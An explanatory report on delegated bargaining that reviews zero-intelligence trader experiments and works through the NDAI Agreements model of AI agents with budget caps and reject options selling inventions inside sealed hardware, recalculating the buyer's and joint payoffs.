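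A single budget for several purchases can also make use of what the agent knows when separate caps would not. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) considers an agent with the same large bias in each of two decisions. Suppose the right amount to spend on each of two goods is anywhere from 0 to 1, and the agent wants to spend 0.5 too much on both. With separate caps of 0.5, it spends 0.5 on each regardless of what it knows, and the combined expected loss is 0.167. A shared budget of 1 halves that loss. The agent spends the whole budget, but because it wants to overspend equally on both goods, it spends more on the one that warrants more.

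## Random traders held to their budgets, from 1993

The purchasing agents in the last section knew the right price but wanted to pay a different one. An agent might instead have no idea what to pay. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested an extreme case using computer programs that chose prices at random. The programs captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, as long as no buyer could pay more than a good was worth to it and no seller could accept less than its cost. In the 100/20 sale, these limits would be a cap of 100 and an acceptance threshold of 20. But the result also depends on Gode and Sunder's market having several buyers and sellers, with many chances to name a price.

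### One line of code

The programs came out of a course on computerised trading that Shyam Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University after the stock market crash of 1987. Sunder recounts in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (2022) that his students wrote trading programs and wanted him to enter one too. He and Dan Gode wrote a strategy in one line of code. Each buyer's program submitted a random price between zero and the good's value, and each seller's program submitted one between the good's cost and 200. The programs had no memory and did not try to maximise profit. When they did about as well as the students, Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a mistake. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

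The programs traded in a double auction, in which buyers submit bids and sellers submit asks. Everyone can see the highest bid and the lowest ask, and a new bid must be higher than the former or a new ask lower than the latter. A sale happens as soon as a bid and an ask meet or cross, at the price quoted first. After each sale, Gode and Sunder's market cancelled the remaining bids and asks, so the traders had to quote again. Stock exchanges use versions of the double auction. The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people trading this way quickly settle near the equilibrium price, at which supply equals demand, even though nobody knows anyone else's values or costs.

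Duffy (2004), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, describes a design in which six programs bought and six sold in trading periods of 30 seconds. In a parallel experiment, 13 people traded in four-minute periods. Gode and Sunder also ran markets in which the programs drew every price from the full range of 0 to 200, regardless of values and costs. They measured efficiency as the traders' total profit divided by the maximum possible.

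| Traders | Prices they could name | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained programs | 0 to 200 | 78.3% |
| Constrained programs | Buyers: 0 to value; sellers: cost to 200 | 98.7% |
| People | Their own choice | 97.6% |

The budget constraint added about 20 percentage points, and on this measure people did no better than the constrained programs. Gode and Sunder concluded that human motives and abilities had an effect of "second-order magnitude at best".

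### How random prices find good trades

According to Sunder, a market can lose gains from trade in three ways. Traders can make deals that lose money, they can miss deals that would have been profitable, or the wrong people can end up trading.

If a price is no higher than the buyer's value and no lower than the seller's cost, the good must be worth at least as much to the buyer as it costs the seller. Two traders who both stay within their budget limits therefore can't reduce their combined gains by trading, however foolish their prices are.

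A random bid is often too low to make a deal, but a buyer who fails can bid again. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, point out that constrained random traders will eventually complete every profitable trade if they have enough time.

Neither the budget constraint nor repetition stops the wrong people from trading. In an example from *Double Auction Dynamics*, a seller can produce a good for $7, and two buyers value it at $19 and $13. Selling to the first buyer yields the largest gain, $12. If the second buyer happens to make the winning bid, the gain is only $6, but no limit is broken because that buyer still makes a profit.

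Competition keeps these losses down. Suppose a seller with no costs takes the highest of several random bids. One buyer values the good at 100, and a large crowd of others value it at 50. Somebody in the crowd will bid close to 50, so the first buyer wins only by bidding above 50, which happens half the time. The average gain is 75. If the crowd valued the good at 90, it would win more often, but each win would lose only 10 of the possible gain, and the average would be 91. If the crowd valued it at 10, each win would lose 90, but the crowd would rarely win, and the average would again be 91. The worst case is 75% of the possible gains, which matches the lower bound Sunder gives for a market where only buyers name prices. Letting sellers name prices too raises the bound to 81%.

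The size of the constraint's effect depends on the values and costs the experimenter chooses. Given enough time, unconstrained random traders will trade every unit, including those that cost more to supply than they are worth to the buyer. Trading every unit would have yielded 88% of the possible gains in one design that Gode and Sunder used in 2003, and 56% in another. The 20-point gap in the 1993 experiment therefore can't be used to predict how much a constraint would add elsewhere.

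### Prices that don't settle

Gode and Sunder also said that prices in their constrained markets converged toward equilibrium. Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. They simulated 150 trading periods with constrained random traders and measured the spread of prices in each. The median standard deviation was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in experiments with people.

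Prices do become less scattered within each period. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs can name the widest range of prices, so they tend to trade first, leaving traders with narrower ranges. But the next period starts with a new set of units, and the wide swings return. Gjerstad and Shachat compare this to a grain exchange where a wheat contract sells for $624 in the morning, then $371, then $736, and ends the day at $514, close to equilibrium. They doubt that anyone would call this convergence, especially if it happened again the next day. Duffy also describes an experiment in which Brewer and colleagues replaced each unit as soon as it sold, so that the ranges never narrowed. Random traders' prices then did not tend to settle, while human traders still found the equilibrium.

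*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) shows that even the average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetric. Suppose ten sellers each have a cost of 20, and only six buyers want the good. Competition between the sellers should push the price down to about 20. Random sellers never accept less than 20 and usually get more, so their average price is too high. Cliff and Bruten argue that prices in Gode and Sunder's experiments averaged out near equilibrium because of the particular markets used. They propose slightly smarter programs that adjust their profit margins in response to recent quotes and sales. The results of these programs are closer to those of people.

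These objections leave the efficiency result largely intact, because a price away from equilibrium mostly moves money between traders. In *Reducing Price Fluctuation in Continuous Double Auctions*, Niu, Cai and colleagues (2006) simulated a market with ten buyers and ten sellers. Constrained random traders achieved 95.7% of the possible gains, although their prices typically differed from equilibrium by 15.6%. More sophisticated programs achieved 99.2%, and their prices typically differed by 4.2%. Setting each price at the average of the last four matched pairs of quotes reduced the random traders' typical difference to 12.2% and left their efficiency unchanged.

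### Who imposes the limit

Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute Gode and Sunder's description of the constraint as a budget constraint, part of the "market discipline". Gode and Sunder credited the high efficiency to the rules of the market rather than to anything the traders wanted. Gjerstad and Shachat accept that a market might stop buyers from spending money they don't have. But a buyer with 150 to spend can afford to pay 120 for a good worth 100 to them. The market's organisers have no reason to forbid this, and they don't know what the good is worth to the buyer. To enforce a rule against it, they would have to interrogate buyers, search them and confiscate their spare cash.

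Gjerstad and Shachat argue that the budget constraint is really individual rationality, the refusal of deals that would leave a trader worse off. The programs without it did much worse, so the traders' behaviour must matter. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* likewise argues that the constrained programs are more rational than economists had thought, because they accept only deals that leave them better off, even though they don't look for the best one.

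Gode and Sunder had already suggested in *Double Auction Dynamics* that the same fact can be described as behaviour or as a rule, such as when sellers are said to choose the highest bid or the market is said to give it priority. Sunder's 2022 account doesn't cite Gjerstad and Shachat, but it calls the constraint a form of individual rationality "so weak as to be almost indistinguishable from" a budget limit. This drops the claim that traders need no rationality but keeps the claim that they need very little.

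Gjerstad and Shachat seem right about open markets, but their objection is weaker when a principal employs an agent. A principal who knows that a good is worth 100 can set the agent's cap at 100 without asking anyone, and the agent then doesn't need the judgment to refuse a price of 120. The objection applies again if the principal doesn't know the value or just gives the agent whatever money is available. A payment card with 500 on it won't stop an agent from paying 120 for a good worth 100.

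### One quote each

Gode and Sunder described cancelling all quotes after each sale as a simplification. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, found that it was crucial. They simulated markets in which each trader could buy or sell one unit, with values and costs drawn evenly between 0 and 1. In one version, all quotes were cancelled after each sale and the remaining traders drew new prices. In the other, each trader drew a single price, which stayed on offer until someone accepted it or trading ended. All the traders obeyed the constraint.

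| Number of traders | Efficiency with new quotes after each sale | Efficiency with one quote each |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 73.5% | 44.1% |
| 200 | 91.0% | 49.7% |
| 1,000 | 94.9% | 51.7% |

LiCalzi and colleagues ran each version 500 times. With 200 traders, the worst run with new quotes captured more of the possible gains (75.9%) than the best run with one quote each (68.4%). Nearly all the difference came from missed deals, which lost 5.5% of the possible gains with new quotes and 49.5% with one quote each. Trades by the wrong people were rarer when each trader had only one quote, because the old quotes stayed in the market and made it harder to win with a poor price.

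LiCalzi and Pellizzari (2008), in *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, conclude that individual rationality isn't enough for efficiency when traders can't redraw their prices, so the rules of the market matter. They also find that learning greatly improves efficiency in this case, but slightly reduces it when traders can redraw. An agent's skill therefore matters most when it has few chances to correct a bad offer. LiCalzi and colleagues got similar efficiency from several rules that cleared quotes only some of the time, so the market doesn't have to clear them after every sale.

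Whether a limit blocks or truncates a quote also matters less when traders can quote again. In *Double Auction Dynamics*, Gode and Sunder imposed a price ceiling of 47 on a market with an equilibrium price of 46.5. One version rejected bids above 47, and another reset them to 47. Both rejected asks above 47, because a seller might object to a lower price. Efficiency hardly changed in either version. A buyer whose bid was rejected bid again on its next turn, so it rarely lost the deal. The average price fell to about 45 when the market rejected high bids, and was somewhat higher when it reset them.

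### When the limit is unreliable

All these traders obeyed their limits. Sunder and Tan (2023), in *Institution vs. Behavior*, tested limits that contain errors. They simulated 20 buyers and 20 sellers with one unit each. Before a trader named each price, the program shifted that trader's limit up or down by a random percentage. A buyer with a value of 500 and errors of up to 20% might have a limit of 430 on one turn and 580 on the next.

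Average efficiency was 96.8% with exact limits, 94.2% with errors of up to 10% and 85.4% with errors of up to 20%. With errors of up to 20% in matching bids and asks as well, efficiency fell to 71.3%. Average prices stayed close to equilibrium throughout, because the errors were as likely to be high as low. But there were too many deals, including some by traders who should not have traded.

Although the errors in the limits average out, their effects don't, because a limit that is too strict usually makes a trader miss one turn, while a limit that is too loose can allow a bad deal that nobody can undo. Repeated quoting makes such a deal more likely. Suppose a good is worth 100 to the buyer and 110 to the seller, so there are no gains from trade and exact limits would prevent a deal. With errors of up to 20%, the buyer's limit can rise to 120 and the seller's can fall to 88. If the two keep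 quoting for long enough, they will eventually make a deal that loses 10 between them.

### From a market to one buyer and one seller

In the 100/20 sale, suppose the buyer's program bids at random between 0 and 100, and the seller's program asks at random between 20 and 100. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, the good sells at the price halfway between them. The chance of a sale falls linearly as the ask rises, so the overall chance equals the chance at the average ask of 60, which is 40%. With a single try, the two principals together gain 32 on average, out of a possible 80. If both programs can draw new prices after each failure, the chance that they still have no deal after n tries is 0.6 to the power n.

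Two unconstrained programs that draw prices between 0 and 200 have a 50% chance of a deal on each try. Every sale creates a gain of 80, so the chance of a deal is also the average share of the possible gain that the pair realises.

| Tries allowed | Share of gains with both limits | Share of gains without limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 75% |
| 5 | 92% | 97% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

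Repetition helps in a single negotiation as it does in the market, but the constraint does not, at least for joint gains. In Gode and Sunder's market, the constraint raised efficiency by preventing trades that lost money overall. The 100/20 sale has no such trades to prevent, so the limits only delay a deal. They would help if the principals weren't sure that a sale made sense. If the seller's outside option were 120 instead of 20, unconstrained programs would still have a 50% chance of making a deal on each try, at a joint loss of 20, while constrained programs would never make one.

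The limits also protect each principal. Without them, the average price is 100, so the buyer gains nothing on average and loses money in half of all deals. With them, the average price is 60, the same as the target, and nobody can lose. Individual prices still vary widely, with a quarter of deals below 40 or above 80. In a market, a seller who would otherwise accept 25 might get a better bid from someone else, but a lone buyer and seller have no competition to move the price towards the target.

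The comparison also assumes that both sides are equally naive. A seller that realised the buyer's program was bidding at random could wait for a high bid. If the number of tries were unlimited and the seller refused everything below 90, it would wait ten tries on average and sell for about 95. The buyer would stay within its cap of 100 but get only about 5 of the gain of 80.

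## The 2025 model of a capped buyer and a seller who can refuse

Gode and Sunder's random traders relied on competition and repeated tries to reach good deals. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models one buyer and one seller who get a single try. Their agents aim at a sensible price but miss it by a random amount. The buyer's agent has a budget cap, and the seller's agent can refuse a low offer. The good is an invention, so the buyer can't judge it without seeing it and can't hand it back afterwards.

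### Why an inventor might show nothing

The economist Kenneth Arrow described the difficulty in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He observed that buyers don't know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have "in effect acquired it without cost". Secure property rights would solve the problem, but Arrow thought the law could provide them only in part. Using an invention tends to reveal it, employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and it is hard to say where one idea ends and a similar one begins.

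In the model by Stephenson and colleagues, an invention is worth ω to the buyer, where ω is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Only the inventor knows ω. An inventor who keeps the invention and develops it alone gets a fraction α₀ of that value. If the inventor shows it to the buyer without protection, the buyer can take it without paying, leaving the inventor with nothing.

With ω at 1 and α₀ at 0.2, this is the 100/20 sale with every value divided by 100. On the original scale, theft would take the inventor from 20 to zero and the buyer from zero to 100. Together they would still have 100, as they would after a sale, so theft itself wastes nothing. Arrow likewise noted that knowledge, once it exists, does the most good when everyone can use it freely. But an inventor who expects theft shows nothing, and the buyer won't pay for something unseen, so the pair loses all 80 of the gains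 from trade.

Stephenson and colleagues give the historical example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer let sailors find their longitude. Officials kept changing the conditions for the reward after seeing the clock, and Harrison got the money only after decades and an intervention by George III. Stephenson and colleagues also cite modern evidence from Gary Dushnitsky and Myles Shaver's study of 1,600 start-ups, which found that many investments never happen because founders fear imitation.

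Inventors have other ways to get paid. *Expropriation and Inventions* (Anton and Yao, 1994) showed that even a poor inventor with no legal protection can reveal everything first and still expect a sizable share of the invention's market value, because the buyer will pay to stop the inventor from selling the idea to a competitor and destroying the buyer's monopoly. In *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002), the inventor reveals part of the idea and puts up money that is lost if the product fails. An inventor with little left to sell would not take that risk, so two competing buyers can infer the value of the hidden part and bid for it. The less money the inventor can put up, the more of the idea they have to give away.

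Stephenson and colleagues leave out these possibilities. They assume a single buyer, so the inventor cannot sell to a competitor of the buyer, and they count their arrangement as a success if both sides do better than they would with no sale. If the buyer could profit from the invention by some other route, the arrangement would also have to earn the buyer more than that route would, so it would succeed only with smaller errors.

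### Bargaining inside sealed hardware

Software can inspect an idea and then reliably forget it, which a human buyer cannot do. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) built a simulated market on this principle in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*. A buyer's agent posted a question and a maximum budget, and sellers' agents replied with priced passages from research papers. The buyer's agent read the passages, bought the ones it wanted and forgot the rest. Agents produced better answers when they could read before buying, and when they had larger budgets. But sellers had to trust the market's operator to erase the unsold passages, and prices were fixed rather than negotiated.

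Stephenson and colleagues replace that trust with a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed part of a processor, designed so that outsiders, including the machine's owner, can't read or change what runs inside. The processor can also issue a cryptographic certificate showing which program it is running, so each side can check the rules before sending in its agent. A sale has five steps:

1. The inventor learns the value of the invention.
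2. Each side decides whether to use the sealed environment. If either declines, there is no sale.
3. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the inventor gives the other agent the invention.
4. Inside, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent and they bargain. The buyer's agent offers a payment or leaves. The inventor's agent checks the payment against the agreed split, then accepts or leaves.
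5. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. If either leaves, or an agreed time runs out, it deletes everything.

The buyer's agent sees the whole invention, but the buyer gets it only by paying. Deletion therefore protects the seller as the threat of legal action does in an ordinary NDA, but nobody has to discover or prove a theft afterwards.

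*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025), a later paper with one author in common, studies forgetting as a commitment in its own right. In its example, a spy wants to sell a list of names to a hostile intelligence service. The service pays before inspecting the list and can get its money back only after taking a pill that erases the names from memory. If it keeps the list, it can insist that the spy take the pill, so that the spy can't sell the list again. The 2025 model of a capped buyer doesn't cover resale. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), a research plan from a British government agency, includes "verifiable forgetting" among the new kinds of contract that software agents might make possible.

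An inventor could instead use cryptography to prove that an invention has some property without revealing how it works. Stephenson and colleagues object that buyers have to know which properties to ask about. A buyer looking for a forklift might get proof that a product lifts 10,000 pounds and burns little fuel, then discover after paying that it is an elephant. The proof can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, confirmation that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes even without technical details.

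### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

No hardware is perfectly secure. Schlegel and Sun mention attacks that infer secrets from the timing of a processor's memory cache or from the pattern of its memory use. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the invention between several providers of sealed hardware, so that a thief would need the pieces held by, say, three out of five. They also ask how valuable an invention would have to be before three providers would gain by colluding.

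They assume that a provider caught stealing would lose its entire business in this kind of computing, which they value at about $7.5 billion. A single breach has a 0.5% chance of being noticed, and a conspiracy of three has a 4.4% chance because it is more conspicuous. Each conspirator therefore faces an expected loss of about $330 million in exchange for a third of the invention's value. On these figures, theft doesn't pay if the invention is worth less than about $1 billion.

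Stephenson and colleagues call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result depends heavily on one of them. If three breaches together are no easier to detect than three separate ones, the chance of detection falls to 1.5% and the limit falls to about $340 million. An inventor whose invention is worth more than the limit would reveal only as much of it as the hardware can protect. The calculations below assume that the invention is worth less than the limit.

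### The price and the budget

The agents split the gains according to the Nash bargaining solution. At a price of P, the inventor gains P − α₀ω compared with keeping the invention, and the buyer gains ω − P. The product of these gains is largest when they are equal, which happens at

P = (1 + α₀)ω / 2.

The inventor's share of the invention's value is therefore

θ = (1 + α₀) / 2,

and the target price is θω. When α₀ is 0.2, θ is 0.6, which gives the familiar price of 60 for a good worth 100. The share is always above one half if the inventor has any outside option, because the inventor gets the value of that option plus half of the gains.

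Stephenson and colleagues use two different budgets. In the main text, the budget equals the value of the invention, so the buyer can never pay more than the invention is worth. But the buyer sets the budget in step 3, before its agent has seen the invention, and so can't yet know that value. In the appendix on errors, the budget is a fixed amount, θ, the target price of the most valuable possible invention. The numerical results use this fixed budget.

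A buyer might prefer a much lower budget as a bargaining tactic, like the cap of 30 in the discussion of Schelling. Stephenson and colleagues point out that the inventor could respond by showing less of the invention. If the inventor showed only a part worth 50, it would sell at the normal price of 30, and the inventor would earn another 10 by developing the rest alone. The total of 40 is more than the 30 from selling everything under the cap. The buyer would gain only 20, half as much as with a generous budget.

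### When the inventor's agent shows too little

The agents in the model can make two kinds of mistake. The inventor's agent can show less of the invention than it should, and the buyer's agent can offer the wrong price.

Stephenson and colleagues treat errors by the inventor's agent as no reason for the inventor to stay away. The agent can't reveal more than it has, so it can only err by revealing too little. The buyer can't steal what the agent does reveal, and the inventor keeps the rest. If the agent reveals only half of an invention worth 100, the inventor ends up with the 40 just calculated, which is less than the 60 from a full sale but more than the 20 from staying away. The same comparison holds for any other fraction.

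These errors still waste gains from trade, and in this example the inventor and the buyer each lose 20. Such errors may also be common. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, told ten language models that they were selling an invention inside secure hardware, and the models' replies averaged only 0.445 on a scale where 1 means full disclosure.

The argument also works only if the invention can be sold in parts. A chemical process, for example, may be useless to both the buyer and the inventor if each has only half of it. If the program released the whole invention at a price based only on the part shown, the inventor could lose by participating. An agent that showed only 20 of the 100 would agree to a price of 12, less than the 20 the inventor could have had alone.

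### When the buyer's agent offers the wrong price

The buyer's agent aims to pay θω but offers θω + e, where e is a payment error that is equally likely to take any value from −E to E. The inventor's agent refuses any offer below the target price, so any negative error prevents the sale. If the offer is above the budget cap θ, the program reduces it to θ and the sale goes ahead. In the terms used earlier, the budget cap is a truncating limit and the reject option is a blocking limit.

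If an invention is worth 0.5 and θ is 0.6, the target price is 0.3. An error of +0.1 raises the payment to 0.4 and leaves the buyer with 0.1 instead of 0.2. With an error of +0.35, the buyer's agent would offer 0.65, but the cap reduces this to 0.6. The buyer still loses 0.1, because the cap suits the best possible invention and this one is only average. An error of −0.05 lowers the offer to 0.25, which the inventor's agent refuses even though the unsold invention is worth only 0.1 to the inventor.

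Half of all errors are negative, so refusals stop half of the sales, however large or small the errors typically are. When θ is 0.6, the buyer's average gain is 0.2 if the agent makes no errors, but drops to just under 0.1 as soon as it makes any.

### What the buyer can expect

Stephenson and colleagues work out the buyer's average payoff for one size of error, E = 2θ. They argue that with larger errors, the buyer might as well offer every inventor the same amount. When E = 2θ, the probability density of the error is 1/(4θ), and the possible outcomes fall into three regions.

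**No trade.** When the error is negative, the inventor's agent refuses and the buyer gets nothing.

**Below the cap.** When the error is between 0 and θ(1 − ω), the buyer pays θω + e and keeps (1 − θ)ω − e. Adding up this payoff over all errors in the region gives

(1 − θ)ω(1 − ω)/4 − θ(1 − ω)²/8,

and averaging over all values of ω gives (1 − 2θ)/24.

**At the cap.** When the error is larger still, the buyer pays θ and keeps ω − θ. This region covers errors from θ(1 − ω) to 2θ, a range of θ(1 + ω), so it contributes

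(ω − θ)(1 + ω)/4,

which averages (5 − 9θ)/24.

The buyer's expected payoff is the sum of these averages:

(6 − 11θ) / 24.

This is positive only if θ is below 6/11, or about 0.545. Since θ equals (1 + α₀)/2, the inventor's outside option must be worth less than one eleventh of the invention's value. At the 0.2 used in the 100/20 sale, the buyer loses 0.025 on average each time it sends an agent to bargain. Three-quarters of the completed deals are made at the cap, so the buyer usually pays 0.6 for inventions worth about 0.56 on average.

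### Smaller and larger errors

Stephenson and colleagues give a formula only for E = 2θ, but the same method works for other errors. Without a cap, the buyer's expected payoff is

(1 − θ − E) / 4.

Half of the sales go through. In those, the buyer would keep (1 − θ)/2 on average at the target price, but overpays by an average of E/2. With a cap of θ, the payoff for errors no larger than θ is

(1 − θ − E)/4 + E²/(12θ),

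and for larger errors it is

(1 − 2θ)/4 + θ²/(12E).

The extra term in the first capped formula is the money the cap saves. It depends on the square of E because a larger error both reaches the cap more often and exceeds it by more. The table gives results for θ = 0.6, with the most valuable possible invention worth 1.

| Largest error (E) | Buyer's payoff without cap | Buyer's payoff with cap |
|---|---|---|
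| No errors | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.022 |
| 0.6 | −0.050 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −0.200 | −0.025 |

A chart in *NDAI Agreements* shows the same break-even points, 0.4 without a cap and 0.6 with one, so the cap lets the buyer tolerate errors 50% larger. The cap makes little difference when errors are 0.2, because the agent rarely reaches it. It protects the buyer most when errors are very large. The expected loss would otherwise grow indefinitely in proportion to the error, but with the cap it can never exceed 0.05 when θ is 0.6. This is because the worst the agent can do is pay 0.6 every time for inventions worth 0.5 on average, and half of the sales fail anyway.

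That limit on the loss doesn't guarantee a profit. Stephenson and colleagues conclude from the 6/11 result that the buyer can tolerate errors of up to 12/11, slightly more than the most valuable invention is worth. But the size of the error in their calculation depends on θ, so the figure holds only when θ is 6/11. The more the inventor could earn alone, the smaller the errors the buyer can tolerate.

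| Inventor's outside option (α₀) | Inventor's share (θ) | Break-even error without cap | Break-even error with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The cap more than doubles the buyer's tolerance for errors when the inventor has a poor outside option, but raises it by only a tenth when α₀ is 0.6. An inventor with good alternatives gets a high price, which raises the cap and leaves the buyer a thin margin. Fairly small errors use up that margin before the cap has much effect. If the inventor's share were one half or less, the buyer would make a profit on average however large the errors were, but the model's even split of gains never brings the share that low.

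None of this would deter an inventor whose agent refuses every offer below the target price. The inventor either gets at least that price, including anything the buyer overpays, or keeps the invention. Large errors do give the buyer a reason to stay away.

### Where the buyer's money goes

Stephenson and colleagues also divide the payoff for E = 2θ into a gain of (1 − θ)/2 if there were no errors, a loss of 1/2 from refused deals, and (θ + 6)/24 recovered through the budget cap. These add up to the correct total, but the loss from refused deals can't be 1/2, because the buyer would gain only (1 − θ)/2 if every deal succeeded. Refusals stop half of the deals and remove half of that gain, or (1 − θ)/4.

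The correct division has four parts:

(1 − θ)/2 − (1 − θ)/4 − θ/2 + 7θ/24.

The third term is the average overpayment without a cap, and the last is the amount the cap saves. When θ is 0.6, the buyer starts with 0.200, loses 0.100 to refusals and 0.300 to overpayment, and recovers 0.175 through the cap, which leaves −0.025, as before. Overpayment is the buyer's largest loss at this size of error, but the original version has no separate term for it.

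### Aiming above the target

In Van Essen's model, buyers protect themselves against failed sales by bidding a little more. Stephenson and colleagues consider the same idea in another appendix. If the buyer tells its agent to aim at θω + d, where d is a small buffer, some offers that would have been slightly too low become acceptable. The buyer gains from those extra deals but pays d more in every deal that would have happened anyway, unless the payment is already at the cap.

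For E = 2θ, the paper finds that a small buffer helps only if θ is below one half, and the inventor's share in the model is always higher than that. This result depends on the very large error. When errors are small, a modest buffer saves many deals at little cost. If θ is 0.6 and errors go up to 0.1, a buffer of 0.1 prevents every refusal and raises the buyer's payoff from 0.076 to 0.111. Once errors exceed about 0.25, a buffer stops helping because too few extra deals succeed to justify paying more for the others.

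The buyer therefore needs to know roughly how large its agent's errors are, as Van Essen's principals do. It also needs a rough idea of the agent's bias, which Stephenson and colleagues leave out because the buyer can correct for it.

### Errors that grow with the price

In their calculations, Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agent's error is the same size whether an invention is worth 0.05 or 0.95, but they acknowledge that errors might be larger for more complex inventions. They expect that the cap would still make taking part worthwhile for both sides, though the total gains could fall substantially.

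A simple variation supports their view of the buyer's side. Suppose errors are proportional to the target price and, when θ is 0.6, are just large enough for an uncapped buyer to break even. The agent then misses by up to 133% of the target. A cap of 0.6 raises the buyer's payoff to 0.045, compared with 0.022 when errors of every size are equally likely for every invention. The cap saves more because the largest overpayments now occur on the most valuable inventions, whose target prices are close to the cap. If complex inventions are not especially valuable, this advantage disappears, and the agent can make its worst mistakes on inventions for which a cap of 0.6 is far too high.

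## How much of the gains survives, and where each limit should sit

Stephenson and colleagues conclude in *NDAI Agreements* that a budget cap and a reject option preserve "most of the efficiency gains" even when the agents are badly flawed. Bottazzi and Park later included a version of this claim in the background they gave to language models playing sellers. The claim is about the combined gains of the buyer and the inventor, but the paper's formulas cover only the buyer's payoff. This report calculates the joint figures below from the paper's assumptions, and they do not appear in the paper itself.

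### Half the gains at any error size

A sale brings the pair a joint gain of (1 − α₀)ω, whatever the price. An even split gives each side gω, where g = 1 − θ, so the joint gain is 2gω. When θ is 0.6, the joint gain averages 0.4 over all inventions.

The inventor's agent refuses every offer below the target price, so half of all sales fail, whatever the invention is worth. The pair therefore keeps exactly half of the possible gains regardless of the size of the errors, which affects only who gets that half.

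| Largest error (E) | Buyer's average gain | Inventor's average gain | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Very small | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.056 | 0.144 | 0.200 |
| 0.4 | 0.022 | 0.178 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1.2 | −0.025 | 0.225 | 0.200 |

An agent that errs by at most a cent loses as many deals as one that errs by thousands of dollars. Making the agent more accurate helps the buyer but doesn't help the buyer and seller together unless it eliminates the errors. When errors exceed 0.6, the inventor earns more on average than if the buyer's agent were perfect.

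*NDAI Agreements* formally proves only that both sides prefer sending their agents to staying away when errors are below some positive size, which is weaker than the claim that most of the gains survive. The result is correct, because half of the gains is better than none, but that size can be small. For an inventor who could earn half of the invention's value on their own, θ is 0.75, and the cap raises the largest error the buyer can tolerate only from 0.25 to 0.29.

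Another appendix of the paper describes errors in the split as minor, because both sides are still better off with a slightly wrong price than with no deal. This is right, but it doesn't fit the rule that the inventor's agent follows. An offer of 59 instead of 60 for a good worth 100 is an error in the split, and under that rule the deal is lost.

### Refusing only offers that would leave the inventor worse off

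Suppose instead that the inventor's agent refuses only offers below the outside option, α₀ω, and that the program reduces any offer above the invention's value, ω, to that value. In the 100/20 sale, the threshold is then 20 instead of 60, and the cap is 100. Neither side can lose on a deal, because every price lies between what the invention is worth to the inventor and to the buyer.

The target price is gω above the outside option and gω below the invention's value. In the 100/20 sale, both margins are 40. An offer therefore fails only if the error is more than gω on the low side. If E is no larger than gω, this never happens. Otherwise the chance of a deal is

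1/2 + gω/(2E).

When θ is 0.6 and errors go up to 0.4, an invention worth 1 always sells, one worth 0.5 sells 75% of the time, and one worth 0.1 sells 55% of the time. Overall, a quarter of sales fail, but this loses only a sixth of the possible gains because most of the failed sales involve inventions worth little.

Weighting each invention by its value gives the share of joint gains that the pair keeps. For errors up to g, the share is

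1 − (E/g)²/6,

and for larger errors it is

1/2 + g/(3E).

If the cap blocks a high offer instead of reducing it, a sale can fail whether the offer is above or below the target. The share is then 1 − (E/g)²/3 for errors up to g, and 2g/(3E) for larger errors. The table compares the three arrangements when θ is 0.6.

| Largest error (E) | The paper's limits | Threshold α₀ω, truncating cap ω | Threshold α₀ω, blocking cap ω |
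|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 96% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 83% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 72% | 44% |
| 1.2 | 50% | 61% | 22% |

With the lower threshold and a truncating cap, the pair keeps most of the gains, though only slightly more than half when errors are very large. Two blocking limits do worse than the paper's rule once errors exceed about 0.53.

With a cap at ω, the buyer gains the same amount whether the cap truncates or blocks, because a sale at that price leaves the buyer with nothing. Only the inventor's gain depends on the type of cap. With a truncating cap, the inventor's average gain stays at 0.2 for every error size, since overpayments make up for low offers and failed sales. With a blocking cap and errors of 1.2, it falls to 0.044. A buyer whose cap equals the invention's value therefore has no reason of its own to care which type it uses, but the inventor has good reason to ask.

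The threshold also affects the buyer's willingness to take part more than the cap does. The next table gives the largest error at which the buyer breaks even when θ is 0.6, under the fixed cap from the paper's appendix.

| The inventor's agent refuses offers below | No cap | Fixed cap of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The target price | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The outside option | 0.65 | 1.40 |

Each change alone raises the tolerance by half or slightly more, but together they multiply it by 3.5. The lower threshold lets the buyer keep cheap purchases, which offset some of the overpayments, and the cap limits how large the overpayments can be.

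### A cap that depends on the invention's value

As long as a truncating cap stays above the inventor's threshold, moving it changes the price of some deals but doesn't prevent any. The fixed cap of 0.6 therefore preserves the same joint gains as a cap at ω. However, a cap at ω prevents the buyer from taking a loss on any purchase, while the fixed cap would still let the buyer pay 0.6 for an invention worth 0.1.

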